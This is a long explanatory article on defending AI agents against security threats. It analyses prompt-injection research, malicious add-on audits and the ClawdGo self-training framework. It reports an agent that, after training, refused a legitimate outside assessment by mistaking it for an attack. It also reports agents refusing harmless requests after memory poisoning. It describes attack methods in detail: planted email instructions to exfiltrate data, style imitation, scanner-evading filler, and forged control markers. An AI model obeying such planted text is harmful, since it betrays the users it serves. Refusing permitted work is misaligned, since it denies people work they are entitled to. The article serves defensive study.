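# Training AI Agents to Recognise Security Threats: Methods and Limits

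## What it means to train an agent's own threat judgement

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools. It searches a mailbox, opens a web page or runs a command, and reads the result before it takes the next step. Strangers wrote much of this text, and some of them wrote it to redirect the agent. The usual defence against hostile input is to put controls, such as filters and permissions, around the program that reads it. Endogenous training instead aims to improve the agent's own ability to tell a threat from ordinary content and to act accordingly. It has two forms. Weight training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In-context training leaves the parameters alone and stores the lessons in files that the agent reads.

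### How an agent reads

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of training against planted instructions, set out the working loop compactly. The agent starts with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a task from the user. At step *t* the model reads the context

*H_t* = (*s*, *t_u*, *a_1* … *a_{t−1}*, *o_1* … *o_{t−1}*)

where *s* is the system prompt, *t_u* the user's task, each *a* an earlier action of the agent and each *o* an observation, meaning whatever a tool returned. From this the model produces its next action: some text, plus any tool calls. The results join the context and the model reads the whole of it again. The run ends at the first step in which the model calls no tool. He and colleagues treat *s* and *t_u* as trusted and every observation as untrusted, because observations come from outside.

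Suppose a user types "summarise my inbox" to an office assistant that can read and send mail. The model calls the mail-reading tool, and thirty emails enter the context as one observation. Normally the model then writes a summary and stops. But an attacker may have sent one of the emails, with an instruction below a plausible question about an invoice, directing the assistant to find a certain document and send it to an outside address. The attacker can do this without access to the agent. If the model then searches for the document, it has begun to carry out the attack. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent reads while working for an honest user.

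In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concluded in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully curable in the way SQL injection was. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database can never run the contents as a command. A language model has no such barrier between data and commands, though programmers instinctively look for one. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, which include both the user's request and the attacker's email.

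Developers do try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the stream in role tags, which show whether the text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. They also train models to rank these sources. Such a tag is a trust label, meaning that it indicates how far the model should trust a piece of text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much effect the tags have inside the model. They wrapped identical stretches of web text in different role tags and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to identify which tag surrounded the text. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations.

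They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The style of the text affected the probe's estimates more than the tags did. For passages of the model's own reasoning, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning with the original tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, which should have marked every word as the user's.

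This matters for security because an attacker cannot forge the tags but can imitate a style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but they also have causal evidence from a different attack, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. When they reworded that text to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

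### An attack on an honest user

Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to talk a model into something its developer forbids. A jailbreak request is itself harmful, so the model can refuse it. In the inbox case, the user is honest and the request is harmless, but the material the agent has to read to do its job contains a hostile sentence. If the agent stops when it meets that sentence, it protects the document but leaves the user without a summary. According to He and colleagues, the agent must ignore the injected instruction while still using the data around it. They also warn that an agent trained with a single score for a whole run may learn to abort or refuse whenever the data looks suspicious.

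For this reason the field needs at least three measures. In a hypothetical test, an agent first runs ten inbox tasks with clean mail and completes nine, so its benign utility, the share of tasks completed when no attack is present, is 90%. It then runs the same ten tasks with a planted instruction in each, and the runs end as follows.

| Outcome of the attacked run | Runs | Attacker succeeds | User's task completed |
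|---|---|---|---|
| Summary written, planted instruction ignored | 5 | no | yes |
| Summary written and document sent | 2 | yes | yes |
| Document sent, no summary | 1 | yes | no |
| Agent stops and does neither | 2 | no | no |

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, is 30%. Utility under attack, the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still completes the user's task, is 70%. The two need not add up to 100%, because an agent can do what both the attacker and the user wanted in the same run, or neither.

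A low ASR on its own is poor evidence of good judgement. An agent that abandoned its task at every planted instruction would have a perfect ASR of 0%, but its utility under attack would also be 0%. If it also stopped at harmless emails in two of the nine clean runs it used to complete, its benign utility would drop from 90% to 70%.

### Where a defence can sit

A defence can sit around the agent, in the model's weights, or in files the agent reads. Defences around the agent include filters that screen incoming text, sandboxes that confine what a program can touch, and permissions that limit which tools the agent may call. A defence in the weights comes from training the model until it tends to disregard planted instructions. The simplest defence in a file is a page of advice. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes one of about 1,200 words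 that the password-manager company wrote for agents that handle credentials. In-context training goes further by having the agent practise and write its own lessons, which accumulate in a security memory of rules, scores and past episodes.

Published classifications divide the field somewhat differently. *AgentSys* (2026) separates model-level robustness, guardrails that detect and clean untrusted content, and system-level control, while *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses only two classes, system-level and model-level. A file of lessons belongs partly to both of those classes, because it is stored outside the model but protects nothing unless the model reads it and acts on it.

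Many security specialists would put the effort into securing the system around the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that model-centred defences are unlikely to be dependable against powerful adversaries, and that designers should harden the whole system, assuming its parts are unreliable. David C relays a simple rule of this kind, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent reading mail from strangers has no tool for sending documents, so a planted instruction to send them fails even if the model is fooled.

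That is hard to beat on security alone, but it also stops the agent from sending the reply its user wanted. Someone who wants invoices read and paid in one go has to grant both powers together. David C accepts this trade-off, arguing that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the opposite case in *Poster: ClawdGo*, a two-page paper on a training framework for agents. Their example is a payment request from someone posing as the chief financial officer. They write that an untrained agent has no basis for recognising the mix of authority, urgency and a bypassed procedure, and that no platform-level control addresses attacks on the agent's judgement. The second claim is too strong, because a rule that a human must approve every payment would give that request a second look even if the agent noticed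 nothing wrong. A more modest claim still holds, which is that any agent useful enough to deploy makes some decisions on its own, and its judgement is the remaining defence for those decisions.

### The word "endogenous"

Endogenous means arising from within. In April 2026, Li and colleagues used the word for threat judgement that an agent acquires "from the inside", by practising at run time and keeping notes, with no change to the model. They contrasted this with scanners, filters and sandboxes. Taken literally, the word applies equally to training the model's weights, since that also works on the agent's own judgement.

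Other writers on agent security apply the word "endogenous" to threats. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Wuhan University, calls threats endogenous when they stem from flaws inherent in the agent, such as weak reasoning or lost context, and exogenous when an outside adversary starts them. It classes indirect prompt injection as exogenous, although it traces the problem to an architectural weakness, the merging of all sources into one stream. By the survey's definitions, the threats that ClawdGo's endogenous training addresses are largely exogenous.

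The term also has an earlier use in Chinese cybersecurity. Wu (2022), in *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, uses it for both the problem and the remedy. "Endogenous security problems" are the side effects, vulnerabilities and backdoors that every system contains and nobody can completely remove. "Endogenous safety and security" is protection that a system derives from its own architecture, much like a vertebrate's immune system. Wu's mechanism, dynamic heterogeneous redundancy, has several differently built components do the same job and compares their outputs by vote, so that an attack fitted to one component shows up as a disagreement. The set of components also changes over time, which makes what an attacker learned earlier less useful.

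None of this involves teaching a model to judge threats. Wu wants protection that needs no prior knowledge of the attacker, whereas endogenous training usually starts from examples of attacks. The shared word "endogenous" is not evidence that the ClawdGo poster drew on Wu's work. The poster cites nothing by Wu among its thirteen references and names phishing drills for human staff as its precedent.

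### Noticing, judging and acting

Threat judgement consists of three abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. The agent has to notice that something in its context may be hostile, judge whether it is, given what the user wants, and act on that judgement in time.

Agents may be better at detecting attacks than the attacks' success suggests. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, recorded the internal activations of eight open-weight models just before each began to write, and trained linear probes on them to tell whether the latest tool result contained an attack. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 0.5. The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks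 and system prompts that were all absent from its training data. The researchers also tested the base versions of two of the models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and found the signal there too (0.964 and 0.945).

Yet the finished models still followed planted instructions, a mismatch that Dong and colleagues call a knowledge–action gap. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, had an attack success rate of 47.2% on a difficult set of tasks. When they started the model's reasoning with a short warning whenever the probe fired, the rate fell to 2.9%.

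The word "knowledge" needs some caution, because a probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Dong and colleagues found that the signal corresponds to the idea of injection risk in some models and to surface cues in the tool result in others. This also helps reconcile their finding with that of Ye and colleagues, in whose experiments models internally represented planted text as coming from the role it imitated, because a model's activations can contain information about something odd in an email while the model still treats the email's instruction as the user's.

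Judging is harder to locate, because the answer often depends on something outside the suspicious text. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test with 8,400 emails in matched pairs. The emails in each pair had the same professional body and differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authority for the request. Neither contained phrases typical of a crude injection. Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, told the two versions apart with an AUROC of 0.43, and its successor managed 0.59, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

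The comparison is a little unfair to classifiers trained on cruder material, but the test's design shows why the judgement is difficult. When the sender of an email claims authority, the request may be an ordinary errand if the user has asked the agent to deal with the day's requests, but if the user has authorised only reading, the sender is claiming a permission that the user never gave. However skilled the agent is at reading emails, it has to compare the email with what the user delegated to tell which it is.

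An agent can also reach the right verdict for an unreliable reason. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that ignores a command because it treats the web page as data from one that ignores it because the command resembles attacks in its training. Both pass the same test, but the second is likely to fail against a new kind of attack.

An agent needs to recognise a threat before acting on it. In the benchmark that Meller describes, agents do routine office work with traps built in. Most of the thirty scenarios contain no planted command, and the agent meets the threat while carrying out the user's own reasonable request. When asked to open a shared document, Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model in the test, followed a link to a counterfeit login page, fetched the user's real password and submitted it. It explained, correctly and in detail, that the address was a lookalike only after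 it had submitted the password. With the 1,200-word advice file in its context, which includes a rule to check an address before visiting it, the same model flagged the link while it was still summarising the inbox.

1Password wrote both the test and the remedy, and its post gives inconsistent totals. The number of models tested is six in one place and eight in another, and the fall in critical failures is either from 65 to 2 or from 287 to 10. The size of the improvement therefore deserves less weight than the sequence of events in the login case, where the model had all the information it needed to recognise the fraud but used it one step too late.

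Agents may also fail to notice a threat. In another of Meller's scenarios, a user asks the agent to forward a colleague meeting notes that contain database passwords. Without the advice file, every model forwarded the notes without comment in every run. With it, six of the eight models caught the passwords every time, one caught them in two runs out of three, and one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, never caught them.

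## Choosing which attacks to train for

An agent practises responding only to the threats in its training, so a trainer first has to choose them. The training by He and colleagues covers one, indirect prompt injection. ClawdGo, an in-context training framework by Li and colleagues, covers twelve areas, which they call dimensions. They group these by whom the agent is protecting: itself, its owner or the owner's company. They name the dimensions in their poster but don't define them there, so the right-hand column below is based on the ordinary meaning of each term.

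| Layer | Dimension | What the agent has to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Prompt injection | Instructions planted in an email, web page or file |
| | Memory poisoning | False facts or rules planted in the notes it keeps between sessions |
| | Supply chain | Add-ons and tools that a stranger wrote or altered |
| | Credential misuse | Requests for keys or passwords that the task does not need |
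| Owner protection | Phishing relay | Fraudulent messages that it might pass on to its owner as sound |
| | Social engineering | People who pose as someone the owner trusts |
| | Privacy leakage | Private information in material it is about to send |
| | Unsafe network exposure | Services open to the whole internet |
| Enterprise security | Data handling | Company data that must stay in certain places |
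| | Compliance | Laws and company rules that limit what it may do |
| | Insider risk | Harmful requests from people with genuine access |
| | Incident response | What to do once something has gone wrong |

Not all of these are attacks. An agent can break a compliance rule without an attacker being involved, and incident response begins only after an attack. The dimensions that aren't attacks are also harder to score. A tester can score a prompt injection exercise by checking whether the agent followed the planted instructions, but needs the company's own rules to score a compliance exercise.

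### What the agent is in a position to notice

Some attacks leave evidence in the text the agent reads. *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. As in the inbox case, a hidden instruction in an email thread directs the assistant to send the conversation and earlier attachments to an outside address. The instruction doesn't match the user's request, which was only for a summary and requires no outgoing mail. Both the request and the instruction are in the agent's context, so the agent can use judgement to recognise the attack. It should ignore the instruction and finish the summary.

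Memory poisoning takes longer to do damage. The attacker's text arrives by the same routes, but the aim is to get it into the notes that the agent keeps. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted an invented policy rule in the memory of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with wide access to its user's machine. The agent then refused harmless requests in later sessions. An agent has the best chance of catching such a rule just before saving it, when it can still see that the rule came from a stranger's web page. That information may be lost afterwards. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation in the United States, found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and the output of add-ons identically, with no trust levels or expiry dates. An agent that rereads such a note can do little except ask its owner whether the rule is real. The files that hold an agent's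 security lessons are open to the same attack.

An agent can detect some attempts to misuse credentials. Li and colleagues mention an add-on that presents itself as a security patch and requests SSH keys, which give access to remote machines. A patch should not need them, so the agent should withhold the keys and ask its owner. But an attacker can also take credentials without involving the model. MITRE reports that in January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet and obtained credentials for connected applications from a configuration file. A week later, another report showed that flaws in the software around the model could let an attacker take over the machine running OpenClaw within milliseconds, after one click on a crafted link. Training the model's judgement would not have stopped either attack. At most, an agent that helps to set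 up its own server could warn the owner before opening it to the internet.

### Add-ons that look harmless

An OpenClaw add-on, called a skill, is a package of written instructions, often with code, that the owner installs and the agent follows. According to Snyk (2026), a security company, a skill inherits the agent's full permissions, which include running commands, changing files, using stored credentials and sending messages. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, without a security review.

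*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports Snyk's February 2026 audit of 3,984 add-ons. The researchers scanned the add-ons with fixed rules and language-model judges, and found at least one security issue in 1,467 (36.8%) and a critical issue in 534 (13.4%). They confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. Snyk overstated this result in the headline of its blog post by calling the 1,467 "malicious payloads", which is about nineteen times the confirmed number.

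Many of the 1,467 add-ons are carelessly written or merely exposed to risk. The most common issue, found in 17.7% of the add-ons on ClawHub, is fetching content written by strangers, such as forum posts, which is often the add-on's whole purpose. The scanner found the same issue in nine of the hundred most used add-ons on another marketplace, skills.sh. An agent trained to reject every add-on that does this would lose useful tools. It is better for the agent to use them and treat whatever they fetch as untrusted.

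The 76 is a minimum, because the team had no time to review every add-on that the scanner flagged. It also counts republished copies separately, and one account had published more than 40 add-ons that followed the same pattern. A second audit, *ClawdPwned*, judged 49 of 2,556 add-ons likely to be malicious. That is 1.9%, the same share as in Snyk's audit, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems because both audits drew on ClawHub and included some of the same publishers. Other estimates are far higher. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the add-ons it analysed from the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

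Most of the confirmed malicious add-ons carried signs that a careful reader could learn to spot. Snyk's scanner found malicious code patterns in all 76 and hidden or deceptive instructions in 91%. One common technique was an installation step that told the agent to download a program from an unknown site, sometimes in a password-protected archive that automatic scanners could not inspect. But people confirmed these 76 from among the add-ons that the scanner had flagged, so an add-on with no visible sign was unlikely to be counted. The same problem affects Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' claim that their critical-level detectors catch 90–100% of confirmed malicious add-ons.

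A well-made malicious add-on can keep its hostile part on the publisher's site and have the agent fetch instructions or data from there each time the add-on runs. The publisher keeps the site's response harmless during review and changes it later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found this kind of dependency in 21% of the confirmed malicious add-ons and 2.9% of all add-ons on ClawHub. Such a dependency doesn't prove bad intent. The add-on for Moltbook, a social network for agents, regularly checks for new versions of its own instructions and downloads them, which would let the site's operator redirect its users' agents at any time.

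Between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had introduced automatic screening, Unit 42 identified five malicious add-ons that the screening had not blocked. One of them, money-radar, posed as an adviser on banks and brokers. It made the agent download a list of about 60 products before answering any financial question and told it always to use the list's referral links, which earned the publisher money. The publisher could change the list at any time. An agent could notice the compulsory download and the instruction about links, but it could not tell from the add-on's text what the list would later contain.

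Another of the five better shows the value of judgement. Its file began with an encoded command to install malware, followed by 22 megabytes of filler, added because many scanners skip very large files. An agent reading from the top would have seen the command immediately.

When an add-on's text shows no sign of an attack, the agent needs other evidence, such as who published the add-on and which sites it contacts. In one ClawdGo exercise, the agent caught a hijacked add-on because the developer's ID had changed, and reported it to ClawHub. That is good practice, but the ID would not have changed if the attacker had taken over the developer's own account. Popularity is a poor substitute for this evidence. In a demonstration that MITRE describes, researchers exploited flaws in the marketplace's interface to raise a poisoned add-on's download count to more than 4,000 within an hour.

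### An urgent payment from the finance chief

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices and can make payments. Someone emails it under the finance chief's name to say that a supplier needs $50,000 today and that the usual second approval can wait. Like Li and colleagues' example, the email combines authority, urgency and a request to skip normal procedure.

Each sign is weak on its own, because finance chiefs write emails, suppliers have deadlines, and companies make exceptions. MITRE's *Social Engineering* gives "payment" and "urgent" as typical words in fraudulent emails, but honest invoices contain them too. Bypassing the second approver probably deserves the most weight, because that person is the most likely to stop a fraud. The choice of recipient also fits a fraud, since MITRE notes that fraudsters often pick people whose job or access lets them carry out the request, and this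 agent can move money.

The agent should hold the payment, look up the finance chief in the company directory and ask through the number or account listed there. It does not need to decide for itself whether the email is genuine. If the finance chief confirms the request, the payment goes through the normal approval; otherwise the agent reports the email. Replying to the email would not verify the request, since the fraudster may read the reply. An incoming phone call would not verify it either, because a few seconds of public audio are enough to clone a voice, as MITRE's *Deepfake-Assisted Phishing* explains. The agent has to make contact itself, using details that did not come from the message.

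Checking is worthwhile even when fraud is unlikely. Let *p* be the probability that the message is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the agent pays a fraudster, and *c* the cost of the check, including the delay. If the check reliably catches a fraud, it pays for itself whenever

*pL* > *c*

If $50,000 is at stake and a check costs $50, checking is worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud is above 0.1%. Refusing outright would also stop the fraud, but it would block every genuine payment that looked suspicious.

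ClawdGo's agent handled an exercise of this kind by verifying the request through an official channel. It scored 98 out of 100, though the same model plays attacker, defender and marker in that system. An agent without a second channel has to hand the decision to a person, and its report can mislead them. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an assistant whose verdict was influenced by a poisoned memory entry tells a finance worker that a supplier payment has passed the policy checks, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment. If an agent passes on the original message and the warning signs it noticed, the worker can check them before deciding.

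### Did earlier lists leave out the owner?

Li and colleagues write that earlier classifications lack their owner-protection layer. They name two: ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the Top 10 for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks.

The comparison with OWASP omits a more relevant list, the separate Top 10 for agents that OWASP (2025) published in December 2025, four months before the poster. Its ninth entry, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers attackers who use people's trust in an agent to obtain harmful approvals. The supplier payment above is Sotiropoulos's example of it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) attaches a known incident or exploit to six of the ten entries but not to this one, so the evidence for it is thinner than for most of the others.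 Even the list that the poster cites includes sensitive information disclosure, which overlaps with privacy leakage.

ATLAS covers still more of the layer. MITRE's *Impersonation* describes attackers who pose as an executive, a colleague or a vendor, and MITRE's *Phishing* defines all phishing as electronically delivered social engineering. MITRE's *User Harm* covers financial and reputational harm to individual victims. ATLAS also includes a case study of the exposed OpenClaw control panels, which belong under unsafe network exposure. The survey by Xu and colleagues also lists social engineering among the threats to agents.

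So the claim does not hold against the current lists, though a narrower version may. OWASP's ninth entry covers people who trust an agent too much, and the ATLAS entry on impersonation covers deceived targets in general. Li and colleagues focus on fraudsters who deceive the agent itself, and they give the agent exercises to practise on. Any claim about what ATLAS lacks also needs a date, because the list keeps changing. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work, and a move to monthly releases.

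### When the agent has to work out whom to trust

Research on prompt injection usually assumes that every piece of text carries a correct trust label, as He and colleagues do. Deng and colleagues separate trusted user instructions from untrusted external data, and their threat model excludes social engineering that happens outside the agent's own channels. When trust labels are known, an instruction inside a tool result has no authority, regardless of its content.

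*OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), a workshop on securing a payment agent, gives the example of an agent that approves a $50,000 invoice because the description says "CFO pre-approved". The label is enough to determine the right answer here, because the invoice is data from a supplier, and a supplier cannot approve its own invoice. The agent may still get it wrong, since Ye and colleagues found that models often follow the style of a text over its label.

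The finance chief's email also reaches the agent as a tool result, but suppose the owner has told the agent to act on the finance chief's requests. The agent cannot do its job if it ignores every instruction in its mail, but if it obeys every email under the finance chief's name, anyone who can fake that name can give it orders. Awareness training like ClawdGo's targets this unknown-label version of the problem, in which the agent has to work out whom to trust.

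Add-ons raise the same difficulty, because the owner installs an add-on so that the agent will follow its instructions, but a stranger wrote them. With memory, the agent may have known where a note came from but lost that information when saving it. Better software would help more than training there, because if the memory recorded the source of each note, the agent would again have a label to use. Even then, a label can fail. MITRE describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a web page imitated the special markers that control OpenClaw's model, and the model ran a tool that nobody had approved.

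Several of the twelve dimensions do not fit this division. When a user asks the agent to forward notes that contain passwords, the agent knows who is asking and has to consider whether the contents should be shared. With insider risk, a request may be harmful even when the sender's identity is genuine.

The difference affects what a trainer has to build. For the known-label version, a researcher can plant instructions in thousands of documents and automatically score whether the agent carries them out. In the unknown-label version, two identical emails can require opposite responses if one comes from the finance chief and the other from a thief using the same mailbox. An agent cannot learn to tell those emails apart by reading them, however many examples it sees. Training can teach it when to check and whom to ask, but the exercise then needs a company directory, a second communication channel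 and someone to reply.

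## Training by self-play and written notes, with the model unchanged

In ClawdGo, an agent trains itself to handle threats such as suspicious payment requests. It invents an attack, defends against it, marks its own defence and writes down what it learned. The training leaves the model unchanged, so an owner can use the method on a commercial model that only its developer can retrain.

The group behind Li and colleagues' poster also published a longer account of ClawdGo, *AIT Academy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026. It proposes a general curriculum for agents, modelled on the Six Arts of Confucian education, and uses ClawdGo as the security course. It also names the model used in the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

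### One training session

ClawdGo keeps a score from 0 to 100 for each of its twelve dimensions. Each session trains the dimension with the lowest score:

next dimension = arg min_*d* *s_d*

where *s_d* is the agent's current score on dimension *d*. When the published experiments began, the lowest scores were 70 for insider risk, 71 for unsafe network exposure and 73 for supply chain, so insider risk came first.

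The agent then writes a scenario for that dimension or takes one from its library. An insider-risk scenario might involve an employee who has resigned and wants a copy of the customer list for the handover. As attacker, the agent writes a persuasive message from the employee. As defender, it responds, perhaps by asking the employee's manager before sending anything. As evaluator, it marks the defence. It then updates the insider-risk score and records the episode. If the new score is above 71, the next session moves on to unsafe network exposure. The owner can schedule these drills to run unattended.

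Li and colleagues argue that playing all three roles strengthens the agent's understanding of attack and defence together. This is still a conjecture, because they report no comparison with separate models in the three roles. One reason to doubt it is that ClawdGo's attacker keeps the same weights throughout, and only its notes change. When self-play changes a model's weights, the trainer can reward the attacker for getting through, which pushes it towards harder attacks. In *AIT Academy*, Li and colleagues have the evaluator judge the attack as well as the defence, but they describe no consequence for a weak attack.

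### What the agent keeps between sessions

A language model retains nothing from a session unless part of it is saved to a file that the model reads later. ClawdGo's security memory has four layers.

| Layer | Contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | At most ten short security principles | The agent promotes lessons into it, and revises or retires old rules |
| Profile | The score for each dimension and a list of the weakest | The agent updates it after every session |
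| Episode log | The dimension, score, lesson and time of each session | The agent only adds to it |
| Scenario library | Exercises that the agent has written | It grows as the agent writes more |

The rules matter most outside training. The agent keeps them in soul.md, an OpenClaw memory file that affects its behaviour in every later session, including ordinary work for its owner.

Suppose a session on social engineering ends with a high mark and the lesson "confirm payment requests through a contact in the company directory". The lesson first goes into the episode log. It becomes a rule once it passes thresholds for correctness and repetition. Each rule has a confidence level that can decay, and the agent revises or drops the rule when the level falls too low. Li and colleagues compare this to how human memory turns particular experiences into general knowledge.

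The poster gives neither threshold. The correctness test also seems to depend on the evaluator's marks. If it does, a mistaken lesson that the agent kept approving could become a rule. With a limit of ten rules, the agent can't have a separate one for each of the twelve dimensions.

The two accounts disagree about this layer. *AIT Academy* calls the rules immutable, which would leave no room for promotion or revision. The software, offered on ClawHub as an add-on called ClawdGo, differs from both accounts. Its listing gives no source or homepage, but its files largely match the layout that Li and colleagues describe. However, the instructions quoted in a ClawHub scan from May 2026 describe three layers of memory and tell the agent to save rules automatically at the end of each session, which may be a looser procedure than the one in the poster.

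Another automated audit on ClawHub flagged Li and colleagues' add-on for writing to soul.md on first use without clearly asking the owner. It also found that single letters from A to H can start the add-on's training modes, so a stray letter in an ordinary conversation might start one by accident. The audit found no clear sign of malice, but an agent trained to be careful about add-ons would still have good reason to ask its owner before installing this one.

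### The reported results

Li and colleagues tested one live OpenClaw agent under four conditions. The agent had already completed 47 training sessions and had an average score of 80.9, so the comparisons include no untrained baseline.

| Condition | Sessions | Average before | Average after | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score first | 16 | 80.9 | 96.9 | 11 |
| "Uniform-random" choice | 16 | 80.9 | 90.4 | 7 |
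| Memory kept after the first run | 5 | 96.9 | 96.9 | not given |
| Profile reset before each session | 5 | 80.9 | 83.3 | 4 |

The last column has two conflicting explanations. In the poster, Li and colleagues write of "covering" 11 dimensions, which suggests that the agent practised them. In *AIT Academy*, they say that 11 dimensions reached a threshold of 90. The second explanation can't be right, because all twelve dimensions ended that run above 90, with the lowest at 91. *AIT Academy* also gives four sessions for the last condition, while the poster gives five.

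In a separate mode, the agent turned notices of software flaws, phishing reports and analyses of email fraud into 32 new training scenarios, with at least one for every dimension. All 32 passed a format check, which confirmed that they had the required structure but gave little evidence that they were realistic or difficult. They were also unevenly spread, with six on unsafe network exposure and five on supply chain, but only one each on compliance, incident response and privacy leakage. An agent that practises repeatedly on a single privacy scenario may learn little about privacy beyond that scenario.

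Li and colleagues write that the results demonstrate the framework and that large-scale evaluation is future work, which is a fair description. The experiments show that an agent can run the whole loop, keep its files in order and produce new material without anyone retraining the model. The scores are poor evidence that the agent got better at resisting attacks.

### The agent marks its own work

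The agent gave itself the marks that rose from 80.9 to 96.9. A better defence would raise them, but so would easier attacks or more lenient marking. Li and colleagues used no independent judge and no fixed set of attacks, so they cannot tell which of these caused the rise.

The agent's notes make the problem worse. If they include a rule about confirming payments through the company directory, the evaluator presumably reads the same rule as the defender and will tend to give a high mark to any defence that follows it, whether or not the rule would have stopped a real fraudster. The defender may also see the attacker's planning, because Li and colleagues have the agent play the roles in sequence within one session and don't say whether they hide it. A defender that can read the plan has a much easier job than an agent that comes across the attacker's message in a crowded inbox.

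Even without seeing the plan, the defender can expect an attack, because every session contains one. An agent that called everything an attack could therefore do well in these drills, even though most real mail is harmless. The only outside assessment that Li and colleagues mention gives some reason for concern, because the agent, after 63 sessions, mistook the assessment for an attack and refused to take it. The 63 sessions were the 47 earlier ones plus the 16 in the first experiment, so this was probably the agent that had just given itself a score of 96.9.

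Ignorance shared by all three roles is harder to fix. Suppose the model does not know how easily a fraudster can clone a voice. As attacker, it will not think of following up a fraudulent email with a phone call in a cloned voice. As defender, it may accept such a call as confirmation, and as evaluator, it will see nothing wrong with doing so. In *AIT Academy*, Li and colleagues acknowledge that all three roles share the agent's blind spots, and conclude that the method needs outside evaluation, either by human testers or with attacks kept out of training. They also acknowledge that they used a single starting profile and did not test for statistical significance.

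Li and colleagues also report no attack success rate, which is what an attacker would care about, and their mark of 96.9 cannot be converted into one. ClawHub's scan describes their add-on as text-only, so the defender probably explains what it would do and does not operate a real mailbox or payment system. An evaluator that read only explanations might have given full marks to Claude Opus 4.6 in the 1Password login case, where the explanation was correct but came too late.

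Li and colleagues have promised a full paper with pseudocode, formal definitions and the score after every session. As of October 2026, neither that paper nor an independent replication appears to be public. *AIT Academy* is the fullest account, and it repeats the same experiments.

### A baseline that was not random

Li and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the order of training, because choosing the weakest dimension beat "uniform-random" choice by 6.5 points. But in the supposedly random run, the agent chose prompt injection in nine consecutive sessions, from the eighth to the sixteenth, although its score on that dimension was already above 98.

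A uniform random choice among twelve dimensions would almost never do that. Whatever the first of the nine choices is, each of the next eight has a one-in-twelve chance of matching it, so the probability is

(1/12)^8 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁹

or about 2 in a billion. Even if the run of nine could start anywhere in the sixteen sessions, the probability is only about 17 in a billion. Something other than uniform chance was making the choice. Li and colleagues write that "the agent selected" the dimension, so perhaps they asked the language model to pick at random and it got stuck. They call the problem "dimension fixation" and treat it as a weakness of uniform scheduling, when it is really evidence that they did not have a uniform schedule.

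The fault has a large effect on the comparison. With prompt injection already above 98, those nine sessions could add less than two points to one score, or less than 0.2 to the average. Almost the whole gain of 9.5 must therefore have come from the first seven sessions. A truly random schedule would have kept moving between dimensions. In sixteen sessions it would practise, on average,

12 × (1 − (11/12)^16) ≈ 9

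of the twelve, compared with seven in the faulty run and eleven when the lowest score came first.

The number of dimensions practised may explain nearly all of the difference. If the last column of the results counts practised dimensions, the agent gained about 17 points per dimension when it practised the lowest-scoring dimension first, and about 16 in the faulty run. On those figures, each practised dimension improved by a similar amount, and the better schedule covered more of them. An owner could cover all twelve dimensions in twelve sessions by working down the list in order, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

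Training on the weakest dimension is still a sensible way to spend limited training time, but the agent itself judges which dimension is weakest. If the evaluator overrates the agent on some dimension, the agent will keep training on others, and the dimension most in need of practice may get the least.

### Resetting the memory also resets the score

The memory experiment has a larger reported effect. The agent that kept its files stayed at 96.9, while the one whose profile was reset before each session reached only 83.3. Li and colleagues take the 13.6-point gap as proof that persistent memory is the main source of improvement.

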